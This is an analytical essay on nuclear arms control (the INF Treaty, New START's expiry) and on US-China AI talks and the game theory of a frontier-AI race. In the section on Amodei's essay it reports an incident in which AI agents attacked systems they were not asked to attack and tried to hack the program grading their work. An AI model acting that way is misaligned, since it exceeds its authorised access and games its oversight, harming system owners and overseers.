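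Washington left the treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia deployed the missile in the meantime. The Trump administration announced in October 2018 that it would leave, suspended its obligations the following February and withdrew on 2 August 2019. The political scientist Lanoszka defended the suspension that year, arguing that tight budgets and military conditions in Europe would keep any new arms race from spiralling.

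Both sides have returned to these weapons, though the known deployments are still far smaller than the arsenals of 1987. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended. In April 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, and that July it announced plans with Germany to station long-range missiles on German territory from 2026. Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. In August 2025 Moscow dropped its self-imposed moratorium on deploying missiles of this class, and in December Belarus announced that the Oreshnik had arrived in the country.

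## New START, 2011–2026: limits after inspections stopped

After the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) was the only agreement that still limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, and it was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. No inspector visited a base under the treaty after 2020, and for most of its last four years Russia was at war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming. Both governments nevertheless said they were keeping to the treaty's limits.

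### Counting the warheads themselves

New START set three ceilings for each country:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, counting those on missiles ready for launch plus one for each heavy bomber
- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, whether deployed or not

The third ceiling stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill in a crisis. Both countries met all three ceilings by the February 2018 deadline.

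Unlike the SALT agreements, New START counted the actual warheads on each missile, so it needed inspectors. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, according to NTI (2021). According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), up to ten of these could be warhead checks, in which the hosts declared how many warheads were on every missile at a base and the inspectors then chose one missile to examine.

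Suppose Russia had secretly put one extra warhead on each of 47 of its roughly 470 deployed missiles. The extra warheads would have equaled 3 percent of the treaty's warhead ceiling, and ten random checks would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If Russia had done this with only one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10 percent, but it would have gained only four or five warheads.

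Each side also declared its totals twice a year and notified the other whenever a missile entered or left service. By early 2023 the two countries had carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged about 25,000 notifications.

### The inspectors leave and the ceilings stay

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections restart. The State Department found Russia in breach of the treaty on 31 January 2023, and three weeks later Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms control talks.

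Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to respect the ceilings until the treaty expired. The United States said it would respect them too. It called Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid and withheld its own notifications in response, but in 2023 it published totals of 662 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,419 warheads, as HSToday reported.

Inspections were probably more useful to the United States than to Russia, which could already learn a lot about American forces from budgets and congressional hearings. Russia could therefore refuse them to punish the United States over Ukraine without losing much itself. Abandoning the ceilings, by contrast, would have freed the United States to expand its forces too.

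### What each side could tell from outside

Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed. With so little room, a single submarine returning from a long overhaul with its missiles could have put Russia over the limit. American officials therefore had a hard question to answer without inspectors, and they answered it cautiously:

- For 2022, they could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year. They thought it was probably below the limit by December and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.
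- In mid-2023 they saw no significant activity above the ceilings but warned that their confidence would "diminish over time", as Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* reported.
- For 2024, they had "high confidence" that Russia had done nothing on a large scale above the limits. They thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for part of the year. The State Department judged that this did not threaten American security.

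The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of American, German and Russian experts, likewise thought that each side could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers from outside with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure how many warheads the other had.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank critical of arms control, called the phrase "a small number" "obvious gaslighting", arguing that the United States could no longer monitor compliance. This goes too far, because adding hundreds of warheads would have required Russia to open many silos and bring submarines into port, which is much harder to hide than adding five. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* also points out that the Americans suspected the small excess from national technical means alone. But the State Department accepted that these could not replace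 inspections, which would have been "uniquely valuable" for checking the warhead limit.

Moscow said its new weapons fitted within the limits. In December 2024 it repeated its promise to observe them but would not discuss American doubts. Russian officials had also questioned whether the US Navy had done enough to comply with the treaty when it sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its submarines.

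### An offer without a formal answer

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's ceilings for a year after it expired, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but in January he said, "If it expires, it expires." According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi just before the deadline discussed a six-month informal understanding. Neither government announced an agreement. On 5 February 2026 Trump called for a new treaty and said the old one was "badly negotiated" and "being grossly violated" (DW, 2026). Russia had broken the rules on inspections and data, but his own State Department had found at most a small excess over the warhead limit.

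The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) complained that Washington had deliberately not answered the offer, and declared both sides free to choose their next steps. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that month that he knew of no informal agreement. By August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives.

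Since the treaty expired, Washington has mostly prepared options. The day after it expired, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed several in a speech, including larger forces and new shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to put several warheads on its land-based missiles and make all its B-52 bombers nuclear-capable, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Congress had already provided $62 million to start reopening the sealed submarine tubes after 1 March 2026, but *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026) still listed 20 working tubes per submarine that October. Gennady Gatilov, the Russian envoy in Geneva, blamed Washington for the treaty's end but acknowledged in July that it had not officially announced an increase in warheads, according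 to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026).

### Whether they could have expanded

One explanation for this restraint is that neither country could build up quickly, so they gave up nothing by promising it. This is largely true of new missiles and submarines. Russia's Sarmat ICBM is years late, and Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* describes repeated test failures and limited industrial capacity. The American programme to replace missiles, submarines and bombers is also behind schedule. The next class of American submarines will have 192 missile tubes in all, compared with 280 working tubes on the present boats.

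Adding warheads to existing missiles is faster. The Federation of American Scientists estimated how many each side could add:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 in practice, over many months | 200–300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 weapons, the first within days or weeks | hundreds, fairly quickly |

The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it carried, so either side could have loaded its bombers without breaking the limit. Bomber loadings therefore don't show whether the treaty restrained anyone. But Russia could also have put 600 to 700 more warheads on its missiles, which would have taken it to about 2,200, roughly 40 percent over the limit. The work would have been slow and expensive, but Russia had three years between suspending the treaty and its expiry. American intelligence was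 confident that Russia made no such increase.

Inability therefore does not fully explain Moscow's restraint, because it could at least have begun a build-up. It also had a good reason to hold back, since the United States could have responded by adding as many warheads or more. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, similarly warned senators in February 2026 that Russia could sprint ahead if both sides began adding warheads. The limits could survive without inspectors or goodwill because each government had reason to fear the other's response and satellites could detect a large build-up. There was little trust. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee said that Russia "cannot be trusted" and called the treaty's extension naive.

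The test was not very demanding, though. Both countries had planned their new forces around New START's ceilings, much as SALT II's limits roughly matched what both sides wanted in the early 1980s. The United States chose to stay 131 warheads below the ceiling. The Russian total of 1,549 is better evidence that the ceiling mattered, because a government ignoring it would be very unlikely to stop one warhead short. Even so, three years of restraint with a known end date are weak evidence of whether it could last for ten.

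### A third arsenal

The main American objection to keeping the limits concerned China, which the treaty did not cover. China's arsenal was small in 2010, but by March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put it at more than 600 warheads, and American officials expect over 1,000 by 2030. In 2022 the Pentagon projected 1,500 by 2035.

China's build-up changed what Washington thought it would gain from restraint. Under New START the United States could deploy 1,550 warheads against Russia's 1,550. If China deployed another 1,500, the United States would face 3,050 with the same force. That prospect made mutual restraint with Russia (R in the arms-race games) worth less to Washington and gave it a new reason to want the freedom to build. Even perfect Russian compliance and unlimited inspections would not have changed this.

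DiNanno made this argument in his speech, which was circulated in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno 2026). He called China's build-up "the crux of the problem" and described the treaty's expiry as the end of "U.S. unilateral restraint". He also complained that New START had left out Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said two days earlier that it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China".

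DiNanno also accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling its seismic signal, a technique Albert Latter had described in 1959. He saw this as another reason to distrust Beijing, but his case against New START did not depend on it.

The shift in American thinking began before Trump returned to office. In late 2023, a bipartisan congressional commission recommended options for a larger arsenal. In June 2024, Pranay Vaddi, an adviser to Joe Biden, said that the United States might need more deployed weapons within a few years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. Biden left that decision to his successor.

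This reasoning is weak because Russia would see an American build-up meant for China as a threat to itself. Perkovich notes that Washington wants to be able to deter both countries at once and defeat both in a war, and so thinks it needs a larger force than either has. Advocates of a larger American force have not explained how to stop Russia and China from responding. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as the other two combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, China would have to have none. A government that wanted only to be sure it could retaliate would not need to match the combined total, but American policy has also had other aims.

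According to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Gottemoeller thought that keeping the limits for another year would help Washington deal with Beijing, because it could concentrate on China without starting a race with Russia. DiNanno pointed out that the treaty allowed only one extension, but Putin had proposed an informal promise, which did not require extending the treaty.

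China saw little reason to bargain. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the two larger nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. DiNanno argued that American and Russian restraint had given China a chance to catch up. Perkovich thinks China is expanding its arsenal partly so that its missiles could survive an American attack. If he is right, a larger American arsenal would give China another reason to expand its own.

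On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggested that each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. He put the American total at 659, the Russian at 540 and the Chinese at about 492, or 642 if China filled all its silos. No country would have to scrap anything, and they could count each other's missiles and bombers by satellite. The American and Russian figures date from September 2022, because the two countries have exchanged none since. The promise would not limit warheads, so China could keep adding them to its missiles. Lewis presents it as a way to buy time before an arms race begins. The White House proposed a similar stopgap to Moscow in 2009, when an earlier START treaty was about to expire, and Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could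 let in foreign inspectors.

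## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments have announced several such understandings since late 2024, none of which limits what either country may build.

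### One meeting in Geneva, then a gap

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The two sides seem to have had different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the overall relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks. The United States sent specialists in AI safety and critical technologies and wanted to manage specific risks.

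On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording comes from the American government's summary of the meeting, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks resumed, called the agreement the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

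The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump returned to office. An official who urged the incoming team to keep it going found them "far more laissez-faire", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a powerful model that alarmed both governments. Officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, and at the summit the two leaders agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

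### The September summit

Those talks took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, more than two years after Geneva. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, mostly to negotiate about trade, and the Americans proposed that the two countries set up a system to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, had told Reuters that the two sides might agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

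After the summit, each government published its own account of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese State Council called it AI. They also worded the date of the next exchange differently, with the White House promising it "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

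The difference in names is odd because the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as super intelligence, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text does not reflect this. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, and a few days later he ordered his government to adopt it. But it was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. The ambiguity matters little in a promise to exchange views, but a treaty that limited "SI" could cover every chatbot or almost nothing, depending on which meaning applied.

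Xi's emphasis was broader. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and said it "must be kept under human control". He also wanted them to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". That would be difficult for the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

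Separately, the leaders agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported that the Chinese statement on the memorandum gave few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

### Shenzhen, and a dialogue that is hard to find

It is not clear whether the dialogue held its promised November session, and no result from one is known. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said on 11 November that the two countries had launched the dialogue, but this could mean anything from an announcement to a full meeting of delegations. Eight days later, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentioned neither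 a session nor any result.

The new statement on military AI is also less firm than the headlines suggested. Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and to ensure "that AI always remains under human control". It did not mention military AI or any agreement about AI. Trump and Xi may have reached an oral understanding that Beijing chose not to publish, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a specific promise. For now, his description does not bind Beijing, just as Gerard Smith's statements for the SALT record did not bind Moscow.

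Bessent also gave two versions of the promise. The first was that humans should take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and the second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. Using those guns in automatic mode would break the first version but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

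### What the promises require

| Understanding | What each government should do | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Keep the decision to use them under human control | How far AI may filter warnings or recommend a response |
| AI dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The agenda, and how often officials meet |
| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Set up a line of communication | What counts as an incident, and whether anyone must report one |
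| Military AI (Shenzhen, November 2026, as Bessent described it) | Involve a human in major military operations | What "major" and "involve" mean, and whether China accepts this wording |

None of these agreements limits training compute, the number of chips or the abilities of a model. Neither side has to admit inspectors or hand over data, and there is no penalty for breaking a promise.

The Lima statement would be very hard to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer or a computer program approved a launch. Inspectors would have to study the other side's nuclear command system to find out, and that is one of the things a government would be least willing to show a rival. This is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off.

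The promise may not need much verification, though, because few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. The main reason to automate a launch is fear that an enemy will kill the leaders before they can order one. In the 1980s that fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a system that could pass the power to launch to a few officers in a bunker if contact with Moscow was lost during an attack. Even Perimeter relied on people to launch. Each side's own interest in keeping the Lima promise is probably strong in peacetime, but it might weaken if that side came to fear a sudden attack on its leaders.

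### Confidence-building, not arms control

Lonergan classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. She argues that they might keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but that they would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they have no means of enforcement or verification.

On this account, the measures appeal to two governments that want to compete but fear some of the same things. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. But in a 2021 position paper China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", and neither country wants an AI system to draw it into a nuclear crisis. Lonergan adds that Beijing also sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule,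 so the two governments may mean different things by "risk".

Lonergan is right that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, though a better reason than the lack of verification is that they forbid nothing. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, but it is clearly arms control because it bans biological weapons. The two statements on human control are harder to classify. A promise never to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike limits how a state may use a weapon, so it is arms control in form, though a very weak kind. Lonergan was writing two weeks before Shenzhen, and mostly about the September agreements.

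Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a disagreement among American analysts about how much the talks should attempt. Former Biden official Chris McGuire wants them to lead to some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Triolo would settle for agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. The Brookings article considers both goals too ambitious for the next phase. That looks correct, since the two governments have not yet defined what counts as an incident.

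### The hotline of 1963

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was originally a teleprinter. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced his final concession over Moscow radio to save time. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963. It required each government to keep its end working around the clock and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require either to send any.

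The link proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages. It sped up both reassurances and threats. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the carrier aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet vessels were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow did not have to rely entirely on his word. Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance.

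Reassuring a rival over an AI channel would be harder. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company by mistake, and Washington thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Beijing will take it for an attack. If Washington values avoiding the resulting crisis at 100, a call that Beijing is sure to believe is worth 5, and Washington should make it unless it would reveal secrets worth more than that. If Beijing would believe the explanation only half the time, the call is worth 2.5. Johnson's message was credible partly because the Soviets could see where the aircraft went, but China could not easily check that an AI agent had acted without orders. An explanation detailed enough to convince Beijing might also reveal how the agent works.

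Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on what to report. A government knows when it has launched a missile, but it may not know that a private company's model has misbehaved, or who is using a model that anyone can download. Bessent complained in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models well enough. Each side may therefore see the other's ordinary AI industry as an incident that should be reported.

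### Rules for ships that shadow each other

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required more than the hotline did, because it set rules for how captains behaved. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions but set no fixed distance. It barred crews from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks and from dazzling the bridge with searchlights. Each navy had to give notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft, and the two met every year to review complaints.

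The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked fairly well. Dangerous encounters became less common, though they didn't stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The navies kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had wrecked most other cooperation. The agreement dealt with a specific danger that both navies had experienced, and each captain could see at once whether the other was obeying. It didn't limit the size of either navy or its weapons.

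In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose modelling AI talks on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that such talks last when they are regular and narrow, and when both sides get something practical from them. But Beijing can easily suspend such talks. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to withhold contact in a crisis, whereas Moscow and Washington usually treated their hotline as something to use in one.

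Little evidence suggests that either Cold War measure led to limits on weapons. The superpowers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months after the hotline memorandum, but they had been negotiating over tests for five years, and Khrushchev had other reasons to settle that summer. They signed the incidents agreement the day before SALT I, after two and a half years of talks on missiles. In each case, one political thaw produced both the modest measure and the treaty. A hotline can therefore be an early sign that two governments are ready to bargain, but they can also have one for decades and keep building weapons, as the superpowers did.

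### What either side gave up

The strongest evidence that both governments see a shared danger is Washington's change of mind in 2026. The administration had let the talks lapse, but it revived them after seeing what a new model could do, even while saying publicly that it meant to win the AI race. China's motives are less certain. If Geopolitechs is right that Beijing values AI talks as an important part of the wider relationship, Beijing might have agreed to them without being much afraid of AI.

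The promises themselves prove less, because a government that planned to exploit every advantage in AI could have made them all without changing its plans. The United States, for example, had already declared a policy of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions by the time of the Lima statement. None of the four understandings was therefore a costly signal in Kydd's sense, and Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons was a weak signal for the same reason.

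Neither side made concessions on capability. The United States tightened its chip export controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and at the summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Xi asked for cooperation on safety but did not offer to slow any Chinese programme.

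Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued that they required mutual self-interest, not trust. The results are consistent with that but are a very weak test of it, since neither government would gain much by cheating on a promise to talk. The incident channel could provide a better test if Washington or Beijing used it to report an accident that embarrassed its own laboratories and that the other side would not otherwise have discovered. The reporting government would then be accepting embarrassment to gain the other's confidence.

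## Whether both sides would prefer a limit on frontier AI to a race

Washington and Beijing could promise to talk about AI without deciding whether they would rather limit it or race to build it, but agreeing to a real limit would require them to decide. For example, they could agree to slow their companies' improvement of the most capable models by capping training compute or requiring long safety checks before each advance. Each government would have to compare that limit with an open race and with what it could gain by cheating.

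Analysts disagree about whether both sides would prefer a limit to a race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare the contest to a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a rabbit alone. By contrast, RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government would race even if it knew that its rival had stopped.

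### When winning is dangerous too

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If both governments believe that, the one that is behind has a reason to attack before the other finishes, and developers on both sides have a reason to hurry and may lose control of what they build.

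This makes an open race bad for both countries, but either might still cheat on a limit. If any laboratory that builds such a system risks losing control of it, cheating is dangerous even without a competitor. The two countries are then in an assurance game, where each prefers to keep the limit as long as the other does. But if the danger comes mainly from haste, a government whose rival has stopped would be tempted to cheat because it could build the system slowly and more safely.

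Whether a government would keep to a limit depends heavily on how likely it thinks a loss of control is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a lasting lead is worth 10 to a government and falling behind is worth −10. A limit that leaves the two countries level is worth 0 to each, and if either loses control of its AI, both get −100. A government that was sure to win by cheating, provided it kept control of its AI, would still keep the agreement if it put the risk of losing control above about 9 percent. But if it could cut that risk to 2 percent by working slowly and alone, cheating would be worth 7.8 on average, so it would cheat.

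Much of the recent evidence about the danger comes from the companies themselves. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded their work.

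Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He sells the technology, and the incident is stronger evidence than his forecast because it shows that current systems can pursue a goal by means their developers did not intend. It is weaker evidence about whether haste is to blame. Amodei reported similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, which suggests that the problem is not one careless company, although all these companies were racing each other at the time.

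The measured pace of progress supports his first reason, at least for his own company. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. But Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

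### Whether a lead would last

If the winner of the race could keep its lead permanently, a cheater might gain even if its rival caught it at once. The leader might then have no reason to accept a limit unless it thought the race could end in disaster.

So far no lead in AI has lasted long. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were behind the American ones by "several months or more". The gap in hardware is much wider. One estimate, cited in a policy paper by Anthropic, put the total computing capacity of chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese laboratories have still stayed close to the frontier. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* lists Anthropic's explanations, which include smuggled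 chips, rented American computing power in foreign data centres, and distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Faster progress could make the same lead matter more. If models improve twice as fast as before, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate. If AI also speeds up research mainly for whoever has the best AI, the lead could keep growing. The record of Chinese laboratories catching up, though useful, may therefore already be out of date.

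Even a large lead in models might not give a country lasting power over its rival. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Even with advanced AI, a country needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers to build drones, and China is strong in several of these. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China plans to accept having models a year or two behind America's while putting AI into robots, drones and missile systems faster than the Americans do.

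Nobody has shown that a durable lead is possible, but a government may act on the fear that a rival will gain one. American policy is already based on the assumption that the lead matters a great deal. In a paper on who might lead in AI in 2028, Anthropic described a "window of opportunity to lock in that lead" and urged Washington to tighten its chip controls before the window closed.

### A slowdown as long as the lead

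Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
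3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The plan is meant to give companies time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have. It would not halt training.

The second step is limited. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects could overtake them. Amodei also wrote that spending even an extra year or two on making AI follow its developers' intentions could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is only several months, American companies can get that year or two only if China also slows down or their lead grows.

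Amodei wants both a slowdown and a larger American lead. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wrote an essay asking Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. He believed these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

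In November Amodei repeated both aims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a slower pace and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

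American critics objected to the plan for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the company that was winning it help set the pace, especially while it was preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but thought even Anthropic's best safety practices were "woefully inadequate".

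Karpf is right about the conflict of interest, since a slowdown that preserves everyone's place in the race benefits the leader. But commercial interest does not explain all of the support for slowing down. In July, two months before Karpf's essay, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank.

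### How the offer looks from Beijing

Chinese commentators quickly pointed out that Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to contain it. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang called the argument "biased and contradictory". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic was trying to protect itself from Chinese models, which are cheaper and free for anyone to download. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

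Some of these experts saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted their view that both camps wanted to hold China back and preserve American dominance. A later Global Times report, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), noted that the companies calling for restraint were still adding computing power and launching new models.

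The Global Times is a state-backed tabloid, so its articles are better evidence of the case Beijing wants to make than of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But Amodei's own words support its main charge. He asked for measures to slow China and said they would widen the American lead.

The Foreign Ministry was more measured. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, first responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and mentioned a new edition of China's AI safety framework. But he wanted the United Nations as the main channel for any rules and said no country or company could find the solution alone, as Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice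 of true multilateralism* (2026) reported.

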